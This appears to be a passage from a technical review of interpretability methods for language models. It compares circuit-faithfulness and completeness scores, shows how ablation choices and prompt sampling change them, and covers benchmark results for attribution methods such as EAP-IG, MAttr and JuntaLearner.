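- The *completeness score* is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens or features instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the answer.
- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that runs all the way from the prompt's tokens without involving an error node.

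The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from tokens or features, the completeness score is 0.80 however long the paths are. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if every path has two steps and 0.41 if every path has four.

This helps explain Ameisen and colleagues' results for one example prompt. The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The comparison is rough because it combines two prompts,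 but it suggests that most of the difference in replacement scores comes from shorter paths rather than fewer errors at each step.

More recent scores show a similar gap. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of training cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Averaged over 100 prompts, the best method had a completeness score of 0.902 and a replacement score of 0.617. Tokens and features supplied about 90% of the input to the nodes that mattered, but 38% of the influence on the answer originated in error nodes.

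Researchers can raise both scores by making the explanation harder to read. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the transcoder with the largest reconstruction errors had the second-highest replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a graph that uses all the original MLP neurons simplifies nothing, so it has no errors and a replacement score of 1.0.

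Simplifying a graph lowers its completeness score, because Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes with little influence and count them as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.70 with 55 nodes and to 0.58 with 27. Scores may also depend on the length of the text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations and found that they rose with the number of turns. The paper does not establish why.

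Some omissions don't affect the scores. Because the method holds attention fixed, it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but leaves out the step in which an induction head matches the two occurrences of "Aunt". The missing step isn't an error node, so it doesn't lower either score.

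The graphs also show only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognizes a name, other features suppress the ones for declining to answer. Understanding why the model answers can require knowing about the suppressed features, but they don't appear in the graph by default. B in the invented system would also be missing by default. With no components removed, a graph could show A, C and D without any error nodes and get a perfect score on both measures, even though B would preserve 4 of the 10 points if an auditor removed the other three.

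## How far the scores depend on the experimenter's choices

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score of 87% comes from one test. When Miller and colleagues varied the test in ways that had seemed unimportant, the same circuit scored above 100% on some versions and below 0% on others. A score above 100% means the circuit alone favors "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does, and a score below 0% means it favors "John".

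### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe a test of a circuit by six choices:

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, a head's separate inputs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Whole outputs, single connections, full paths from input to output | Whole outputs |
| Replacement value | A value from another prompt, an average, zeros, random noise | Average over contrast prompts |
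| Token positions | All positions, or only specified ones | Specified ones |
| Direction | Ablate in a run on the original prompt, or restore in a run on the contrast prompt | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit made of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. Patching from single contrast prompts gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the scores. Ablating connections at specified positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

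A score that high implies that the excluded connections, taken together, work against the right answer. Yet in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' test, the heads outside the circuit seemed to help. Both results can be correct because the two tests remove different things, but a reader who saw only one could draw the wrong conclusion about the rest of the model.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the model's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gives much higher scores. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first method gives 4/4.5, or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200%, which gives 138%.

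Scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but does not match it on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so that no other prompt could interfere, and the extreme scores remained. These scores occurred on prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero, because dividing by such a small effect magnifies a small error. Before the division, errors on these prompts tended to be smaller than on others. This explains the outliers better than it explains the spread in the middle half of the scores, which a few tiny denominators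 can't produce.

### A known program with two correct circuits

To find out whether the test also affects which circuit is correct, Miller and colleagues used models compiled from short programs, so the algorithm was known in advance. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". A head in the second layer needs each character's position, which it gets through a connection from the input.

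If researchers replace the value on that connection with zeros, they erase the position information and the output changes, so they count the connection as part of the circuit. If they patch in the value from another text instead, the position information stays the same, because the third character is third in every text. The output then doesn't change, so they leave the connection out of the circuit.

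The ACDC paper scored three automated searches against a circuit obtained with zero ablation, although all three searches relied on patching or an approximation to it. The searches appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit obtained with patching. All three then recovered that circuit perfectly.

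### Errors and legitimate questions

A small change in method can move a score from 87% to below zero, which may mean that the score is unreliable. It may instead mean that researchers who use different ablations are asking different questions and shouldn't expect the same answer. Miller and colleagues favor this second reading, and the compiled model supports it because both of its circuits are correct.

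On IOI, a circuit tested by replacing other components' activations with zeros must include the components that indicate a name comes next. If averages are used instead, the circuit only has to choose between names. Both are reasonable definitions of the task. The choices of direction and set are also legitimate, since they distinguish whether components are necessary from whether they are sufficient.

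Other choices are errors. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who propose a circuit of connections should ablate connections, and that those who specify token positions should use them in the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect of ignoring the first rule in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of words. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. In Pythia-410M, a component has about 200 outgoing connections on average, so keeping them all can add many that the search rejected.

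Even a legitimate choice of replacement value can give a misleading score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested attention heads in two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, by replacing their outputs with averages, then repeated the tests with zeros. With zeros, keeping only a comparison set of heads labeled "near-zero" in the larger model preserved more performance for several languages than keeping only the proposed circuit. But removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the circuit's work, or that the zeros removed heads that had been interfering.

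Differences that come only from which prompts were sampled are a problem under either reading. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI score rose steadily as they averaged over more contrast prompts, and Wang and colleagues had used about seven contrast prompts per template.

### Drawing a new sample of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes with the sample of prompts. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and ran the full EAP-IG search on each. For every pair of circuits, they calculated the overlap as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical circuits.

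| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Year later than the one in the prompt | Not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The average was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one entry reaches it, and that entry is uninformative because the circuit contains a single connection.

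Small circuits also inflate the measured instability elsewhere. With the usual settings, the search found only seven connections for IOI in each Llama model. If two seven-connection circuits differ in one connection, they share six of eight distinct connections, an overlap of 0.75, which fails the proposed standard. These circuits were also poor explanations, since their predictions differed from the model's on about two-thirds of the prompts. The results are good evidence against trusting such circuits, but weaker evidence that the mechanism itself varies.

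Changing the settings had an even larger effect. For the year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement values they used. One version produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections but made about the same number of errors. They also collected 330 circuits for this task in GPT-2 small under many settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them. One of that handful ran directly from head 9.9, the IOI name mover, to the logits.

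Part of the variation comes from real differences between prompts. When the researchers measured effects by exact ablation in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Better estimates should therefore make circuits more stable, but they can't remove all the variation.

Wu and colleagues offer one such improvement. EAP-IG multiplies its average slope by the total change in a component's output, as if the output changed equally at every step between the two prompts. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change that occurs at that step:

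score = sum over steps of slope × change in output during that step

Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and doesn't change in the second, and the slopes are 3 and 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1.5, while CEAP gives 3. In models up to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, the circuits CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

The evidence is mixed on how much wording affects circuits. In Méloux and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling the data did. Across the five model-task combinations where both were measured, the average overlap between circuits was 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.43 for resampled data. Wu and colleagues found a much larger effect when they separated sentence templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and the circuits for one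 group shared almost no connections with those for the other.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also took circuits found on one version of IOI and tested them on others, where many scored near or below 0. But several scored just as badly on the version they were found on. The EAP circuit for prompts that mention "Mary" before "John" scored −0.12 on those same prompts, so its failure on other versions is weak evidence that wording changes the mechanism.

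Circuits don't always vary much between runs. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* repeated its search three times with different random seeds and subsets of the data. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful, though three runs are far fewer than 100.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

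- *Equivalence*: the circuit should outperform the model on about half the prompts and do worse on the other half.
- *Independence*: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that researchers added at random.

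The researchers tested two compiled circuits and four from trained models. The compiled circuits behaved as expected. A small model's circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuits for IOI and the year task failed independence, minimality and equivalence. Passing equivalence would have been weak evidence that a circuit matches the model, because the test measures only how often the circuit scores higher than the model. A circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

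Two tests are more lenient and compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This rules out chance, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size usually lacks something essential. Shi and colleagues also removed about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and about half of the year circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

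The results of the removal test depended on what replaced the removed components. With patching, removing the whole model did less damage on both tasks than removing only the circuit. This pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' figure of 129% for the IOI circuit also came from patching and might not hold under zero ablation.

### Faithfulness of 3.48 and 0.07

Sometimes a score is so far from 1 that the circuit clearly leaves out much of the mechanism. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied sentences with a temporary ambiguity. If "After the politician signed the bill" is followed by a comma, the politician signed the bill, but if it is followed by "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. A period or "was" settles the reading of "The guitarist knew the song" in the same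 way.

The researchers looked for learned features that shift a model between the two continuations, and kept those with large estimated effects.

| Model | "Signed the bill" sentences | "Knew the song" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 3.48 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.07 |

A faithfulness of 3.48 means that the circuit's effect was about three and a half times the model's. Hanna and Mueller think that the 65-feature circuit lacked many of the features that favor the comma, so it had too few to offset the features that work against the comma. The low scores suggest that many helpful features were missing. When Hanna and Mueller added features with smaller effects, the Pythia score moved slowly and unevenly toward 1, which supports this explanation. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma. Their formula also averages one ratio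 per sentence, so small denominators may have inflated the 3.48.

Hanna and Mueller could still switch each model's preferred reading by raising the features that detect subjects and lowering those that detect objects, or the reverse. Changing random features had no such effect. They had therefore identified a few influential features with clear functions without explaining most of the behavior, which normally depends on hundreds of partial contributors.

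### How one component becomes many

In the invented system, the replacement value alone can change A's apparent share. With B, C and D off, A scores 6 of the 10 points, or 60%. If researchers instead set those three to their averages over prompts, halfway between off and on, the score is 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 8, or 80%. If they also subtract the score with all four components at their averages, which is 5.5, A's share is (8 − 5.5)/(10 − 5.5), or 56%. A reader could take A for the main mechanism at 80% but for one of several contributors at 56%.

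Several other choices can have the same effect in real models:

| Choice | More likely to suggest one or a few components | More likely to suggest many |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Values from a closely matched prompt, which hide components that act alike on both | Zeros, which also remove what the two prompts share |
| Connections kept | All outgoing connections of the selected components | Only the selected connections |
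| Unit | Whole MLP blocks | Neurons or learned features |
| Direction | Restoring a late head, whose output already contains the work of earlier ones | Removing heads one at a time, which also reveals those earlier ones |
| Prompts | One template | A mixture of templates that use different components |

The scores also depend on how strongly the model shows the behavior on the chosen prompts. Wu and colleagues found that importance was spread over more connections on prompts where the behavior was weak. As the behavior gets stronger, the leading connections contribute much more while the rest change little. For example, if the leading connection contributes 8 points on a strong prompt and the others together contribute 2, it gets 80% of the credit. If it contributes 1 point on a weak prompt and the others together contribute 1.5, it gets 40%. Researchers who study only prompts that a model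 answers confidently will therefore tend to find a more concentrated mechanism.

Mixing templates can mislead in the opposite way. If one head produces the behavior in half the templates and another produces it in the rest, averaging gives each head half the credit, even though only one is responsible on any given prompt. Researchers can distinguish this case from both heads contributing on the same prompt by scoring each template separately before they average.

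### Checks that reveal a reversal

The most direct check is to keep the proposed component or circuit fixed and repeat the test with other replacement values and in both directions. For example, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. If a head is dominant in only one of these tests, researchers should limit their claim to what that test measures.

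Some findings hold when the experimenter makes different choices. Gong and colleagues' conditional ranking of the IOI backups was accurate with all four replacement values they tried, whereas ranking heads by ablating each one separately gave an AUC of only 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with averages. Li and Subramani repeated their comparison of blocks and neurons with averages instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. But their two scoring methods often chose different components, so a general finding about circuits can be reliable even when the list of components isn't. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

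Researchers should also report how often each component appears in the circuit when they resample the prompts. Low overlap between circuits could mean that one component always appears while minor ones vary, or that no component appears consistently, and only the individual frequencies distinguish these cases. Results for single prompts should include the difference in logits as well as the percentage, so that readers can recognize scores inflated by small denominators.

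Finally, a set of heads can look special just because researchers chose the best of many candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tests for this by randomly swapping the labels within pairs and repeating the entire selection. If the shuffled data often yield a set that works as well, the original result could be due to chance. As the paper notes, passing this test doesn't show that the set is minimal or that no other set would work.

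## Attribution methods compared on the same tasks

Experimenters' choices affect scores so much that results from different papers rarely allow a fair comparison of methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), a shared test with fixed models, prompts and scoring. Its circuit track compares methods that rank components or connections by their importance to a task.

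### The circuit track

The track uses the language models GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and school science questions split into an easy and a hard set. Mueller and colleagues include only combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly.

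Researchers develop their circuits on public prompts and submit them for scoring on a private test set, where the IOI prompts contain new names and objects. For each combination, they submit nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, or a ranking from which the benchmark builds them. The benchmark gives everything outside the circuit its value from the contrast prompt and calculates

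faithfulness = [F(S) − F(none)] / [F(M) − F(none)]

F is the average logit difference between the right answer and the answer that would be right on the contrast prompt. It is computed for the circuit S, the whole model M or a fully ablated model.

Two numbers summarize faithfulness across circuit sizes:

- *CPR*, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and a circuit that exceeds the model's score raises it further.
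- *CMD*, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and a faithfulness of 1.5 counts as badly as 0.5.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform a task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the right answer.

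CPR and CMD are both areas computed with circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with more than half the model account for half the score, while those with between 0.1% and 1% of it account for less than a hundredth. A ranking that recovers nothing until the circuit includes the whole model still gets a CPR of about 0.25, because the benchmark interpolates linearly between 0 at half the model and 1 at the full model. Its CMD would be about 0.75, which is close to what random rankings score.

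### The original ranking and later entries

In the original comparison, EAP-IG did best on average. Arad and colleagues give private test scores for eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one. These are the averages for the main early methods:

| Method | What it ranks | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending the prompts | Connections | 1.56 | 0.07 |
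| EAP-IG, blending the components' outputs | Connections | 1.30 | 0.09 |
| EAP | Connections | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching with averaged slopes | Whole components | 0.89 | Not listed |
| Attribution patching | Whole components | 0.59 | Not listed |

A method's two scores can describe different circuits. For IOI in Gemma 2, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single set of circuits could get both, because the gap between a curve and 1 can't be smaller than the gap between their areas:

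CMD ≥ |CPR − 1|

A CPR of 3.20 therefore implies a CMD of at least 2.20. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, another version of the GIM paper, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain that they follow the benchmark in ranking connections by absolute value for CMD, so those that strongly oppose the answer enter the circuit early. When connections are ranked for CPR, these enter last.

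On IOI, exact patching of each connection has a higher CPR than EAP-IG in GPT-2 small (2.30 vs. 1.85) but a lower one in Qwen2.5 (1.21 vs. 1.63). Even perfect measurements of single connections may not identify the best circuit, because building a circuit removes thousands of connections at once.

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition, and three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. In *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from several versions of EAP and a method that learns which connections to keep. This ensemble had an average CPR of 1.83 on three combinations, compared with 1.55 for EAP-IG, but its CMD was no better.

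In *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) resampled the prompts to find connections that help on some samples and hurt on others. They used this check to choose circuits for CPR, but used a different selection rule for CMD. Their entry had the lowest or joint-lowest CMD in four of the nine combinations they attempted. But on the color questions in Llama 3.1, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen2.5.

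Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best one depends on the metric. They did not compare how much computation the methods need. Later entries improved on some of these results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that RelP had the lowest CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-lowest on the other two. GIM's developers reported that it had the best results on the track at the time.

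### Matryoshka attribution

Most of these methods score components or connections separately and then combine the top scorers into a circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a ranking by testing whole sets. Their method (MAttr) works as follows:

1. Give every component a score of zero.
2. Choose a circuit size k at random and take one pair of prompts.
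3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
4. Run the original prompt, but blend each component's output with its output on the contrast prompt. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own output.
5. Adjust the scores to raise the logit difference, then repeat from step 2.

The weights come from the formula

weight = σ(score + c)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and c is the same for every component. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and a circuit size of 2, c is −0.5 and the weights are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. A larger k raises c and therefore every weight, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian dolls. One training run ranks the components for every size. Older methods that learn which components to keep need a separate run for each size, which took about 50 times as much computation in Arora and colleagues'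 tests.

MAttr is closely related to integrated gradients, which averages slopes. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of a simple form of training, MAttr's expected scores match those from integrated gradients, apart from a constant shift and a weighting that depends on how researchers choose k. Further training lets the scores reflect how components work together.

On the private test set, MAttr had an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This means the circuits' average effect was 5.6 times the model's, so their CMD must be at least 4.6. The circuits' effect exceeds the model's because the training objective raises the logit difference without any upper limit, so the method gains by leaving out components that oppose the answer.

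Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR credits this excess and gives too little weight to small circuits. They add a measure called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original prompt's answer higher than the contrast prompt's. This share is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, MAttr beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the units.

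They also found that MAttr's results differ from those of the weaker slope-based methods mainly for MLP blocks and much less for attention heads, so tests restricted to heads would miss much of the difference.

### JuntaLearner

*Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner, which also trains a ranking but patches the circuit itself:

1. Give every attention head a trainable score.
2. Add random noise to the scores and take the top k heads as a set. Do this several times to get several sets.
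3. For each set, patch all its heads together from the contrast prompt into a run on the original prompt, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the scores to favor sets that cause larger falls.
5. Repeat with smaller sets. In GPT-2 small, k decreases from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

A large set can include both a main head and its backup, so the method can detect a loss that removing either head alone would not cause. The smaller sets then help separate important heads from others that happened to be in the same set. In all three models tested, starting with large sets gave better results across the training runs than using single heads throughout. The method can also use witness pinning, but none of its three default settings uses it.

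In the invented system, the two objectives produce different rankings. If we keep a set on and turn everything else off, the best single component is A, the best pair is A and C or A and D (a tie), and the best three are A, C and D. If we turn the set off and keep the rest on, the best single component is still A, but the best pair is A and B, and the best three are A, B and C.

| Ranking | Share of the score kept by the top 1, 2 and 3 | Share lost on removing the top 1, 2 and 3 |
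|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, B (best for keeping) | 60%, 80%, 100% | 40%, 60%, 60% |
| A, B, C, D (best for removing) | 60%, 60%, 80% | 40%, 80%, 100% |

MAttr's objective ranks the backup, B, last, while JuntaLearner's ranks it second. JuntaLearner's objective ranks D last because removing A already eliminates D's contribution. Ranking the components by the effect of removing each one separately would also put B last, so JuntaLearner's advantage here comes from testing components in sets.

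### Kill, net and the circuit recognition score

*Slaying the Hydra* adds two measures to faithfulness. *Kill* is the share of the behavior lost when researchers patch the circuit:

kill = [F(M) − F(M \ S)] / [F(M) − F(none)]

It equals 1 minus the completeness score for removing a whole circuit. *Net* measures whether the damage is specific to the task:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

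Suppose removing a circuit eliminates 90% of performance on its own task and 30%, 10%, 0% and −20% on four others. The negative value counts as zero, so the average damage to the other tasks is 10% and net is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The result depends on which other tasks researchers include.

The *circuit recognition score* (CRS) summarizes any of these measures over circuit sizes:

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, hⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

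Here hⱼ is the measure at one circuit size, and wⱼ is the spacing between neighboring sizes on a logarithmic scale. For kill and net, the sizes normally run from 1 to 25 heads, and the result for the top head counts about 17 times as much as the result for all 25. Unlike CPR and CMD, CRS neither rewards nor penalizes values above 1.

This weighting favors methods that find a few powerful heads quickly. It can't show whether a behavior depends on only a few heads, because a low score could mean either that the method ranked the heads poorly or that the behavior is spread over many partial contributors.

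### Fifteen combinations of model and task

*Slaying the Hydra* compares the methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The five tasks are IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence of words, and remembering which object is in which box. The table gives each method's average and lowest CRS across the fifteen model-task combinations.

| Method | Average kill | Average faithfulness | Average net | Lowest kill | Lowest faithfulness | Lowest net |
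|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Exact patching of single heads, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
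| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| EAP, by size | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 | −0.11 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| EAP-IG, by size | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.24 | −0.11 |

A signed ranking puts the most helpful heads first and harmful ones last, while a ranking by size orders them by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts. Choosing between these rankings matters far more than choosing between the top two methods. Using signs improves exact patching by 0.07 to 0.09 on the three averages. JuntaLearner with one setting per model beats signed exact patching by only 0.01 on kill and net, and ties with it on faithfulness. Signed exact patching therefore does almost as well as JuntaLearner on average, even though it patches heads one at a time and can't measure interactions between them.

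Tuning adds 0.02 to JuntaLearner's kill and faithfulness scores and 0.06 to its net score. The researchers trained 572 configurations and picked the best one for each combination and measure, so these figures show what JuntaLearner can achieve after an extensive search. They ran no comparable search for exact patching, and they used the settings published by MAttr's developers.

MAttr has the best worst-case faithfulness (0.42) and beats JuntaLearner's default setting on faithfulness in eight of the fifteen combinations. JuntaLearner's default beats MAttr on kill in twelve combinations and on net in thirteen. Each method therefore tends to do well on the kind of intervention it trains on.

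The EAP-IG results show why kill scores need a check for specificity. On Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG matches the best methods on kill score in four of five tasks, but its net score is negative in three. Its top heads overlap more across tasks than those found by exact patching (0.28 against 0.12), so removing them also damages other behaviors.

The same researchers proposed JuntaLearner and the kill, net and CRS measures. Two of the paper's three headline measures score the effect of removing a circuit, which JuntaLearner is trained to maximize. That doesn't make the measures wrong, and the paper also reports where MAttr wins, but an independent comparison would be more convincing, especially when the lead is so small.

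### What the methods cost

Exact patching needs a run for every head on every pair of prompts. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 pairs require 102,400 runs. The number of runs JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompt pairs, and doesn't grow with the number of heads.

On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes and exact patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, exact patching finished in seconds to minutes, and JuntaLearner was 2–8 times slower. These times exclude the search for good settings. EAP and EAP-IG also avoid a separate run for each head, but their rankings scored lower. On GPT-2 small, signed exact patching performs about as well as JuntaLearner's default, so there is little practical reason to train a ranking for that model.

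### When the summary reverses the result

*Slaying the Hydra* also tests JuntaLearner on the benchmark's public prompts, with one untuned run for each of twelve combinations, and compares it with the circuits that MAttr's developers released. JuntaLearner leads on kill and net, but which method leads on faithfulness depends on how faithfulness is summarized. MAttr leads on CPR, mostly because its circuits exceed the model's score, and on CRS, because its faithfulness rises earlier on average. JuntaLearner leads on CMD, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. By that measure, MAttr's circuits are worse than a ranking that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model.

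The summary can reverse a result even when the difference is smaller than this. For subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, the paper compares two faithfulness curves. In one, circuits recover some of the behavior from the smallest size onward. The other stays at zero until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, then rises above the model's score.

| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
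| Early recovery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late recovery | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on CPR and slightly better on CMD, but the early curve scores clearly better on CRS. A researcher looking for a handful of heads to study would prefer the early curve, while results below 1% don't matter to someone who plans to keep half the model.

### Why compiled models may flatter simple methods

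Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most compiled models lack the interactions that make ranking difficult, so these models may not offer a fairer test even though their circuits are known. The team examined 129 compiled programs from InterpBench, a collection used to evaluate circuit searches. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and pair of prompts. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

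The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations uses another input that differs between the prompts, for instance when it compares two counts.

When components don't interact, a method that tests them one at a time can safely ignore the rest of the model's state. High scores on these programs show that a method can recover a circuit under favorable conditions, but they are weak evidence that it will work in a trained model with backups or components that depend on each other.

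### Which method answers which question

| Method | Question it answers | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | What does a component contribute along a chosen path? | Separate runs for each sender and receiver | Backups that are inactive in the intact model |
| Removal effect | How much does the behavior depend on this component? | One patched run per component and prompt pair | Components that others can replace |
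| Restoration effect | How much can this component restore alone? | One patched run per component and prompt pair | Components that need a partner |
| Single-component interaction | How much does a component's effect depend on the rest of the model? | Both patched runs, plus one ordinary run on each prompt | Which partners are involved, and interactions that cancel |
| Attribution patching and EAP | What would each removal do, approximately? | Two runs and a backward pass | Flat slopes, and components that others can replace |
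| EAP-IG | How much does each connection matter on average between the two prompts? | A few more passes than EAP | Differences between the states it averages |
| GIM | Which components matter when several attention scores change together? | Similar to EAP | Backups that start working only after a removal |
| CoAx | Which components matter more after a particular removal? | Two rounds of single ablations | Backups for components not chosen in advance |
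| Witness pinning | What would a removal do if chosen components could not respond? | Extra runs for each choice of components to pin | Effects that pass through a pinned component |
| Shapley value | What is a component's average contribution over all orders? | 2ⁿ combinations for n components, or many samples | The difference between a backup and a steady helper |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | How does a component's contribution vary with the others? | All 2ⁿ combinations | Which partners cause the variation |
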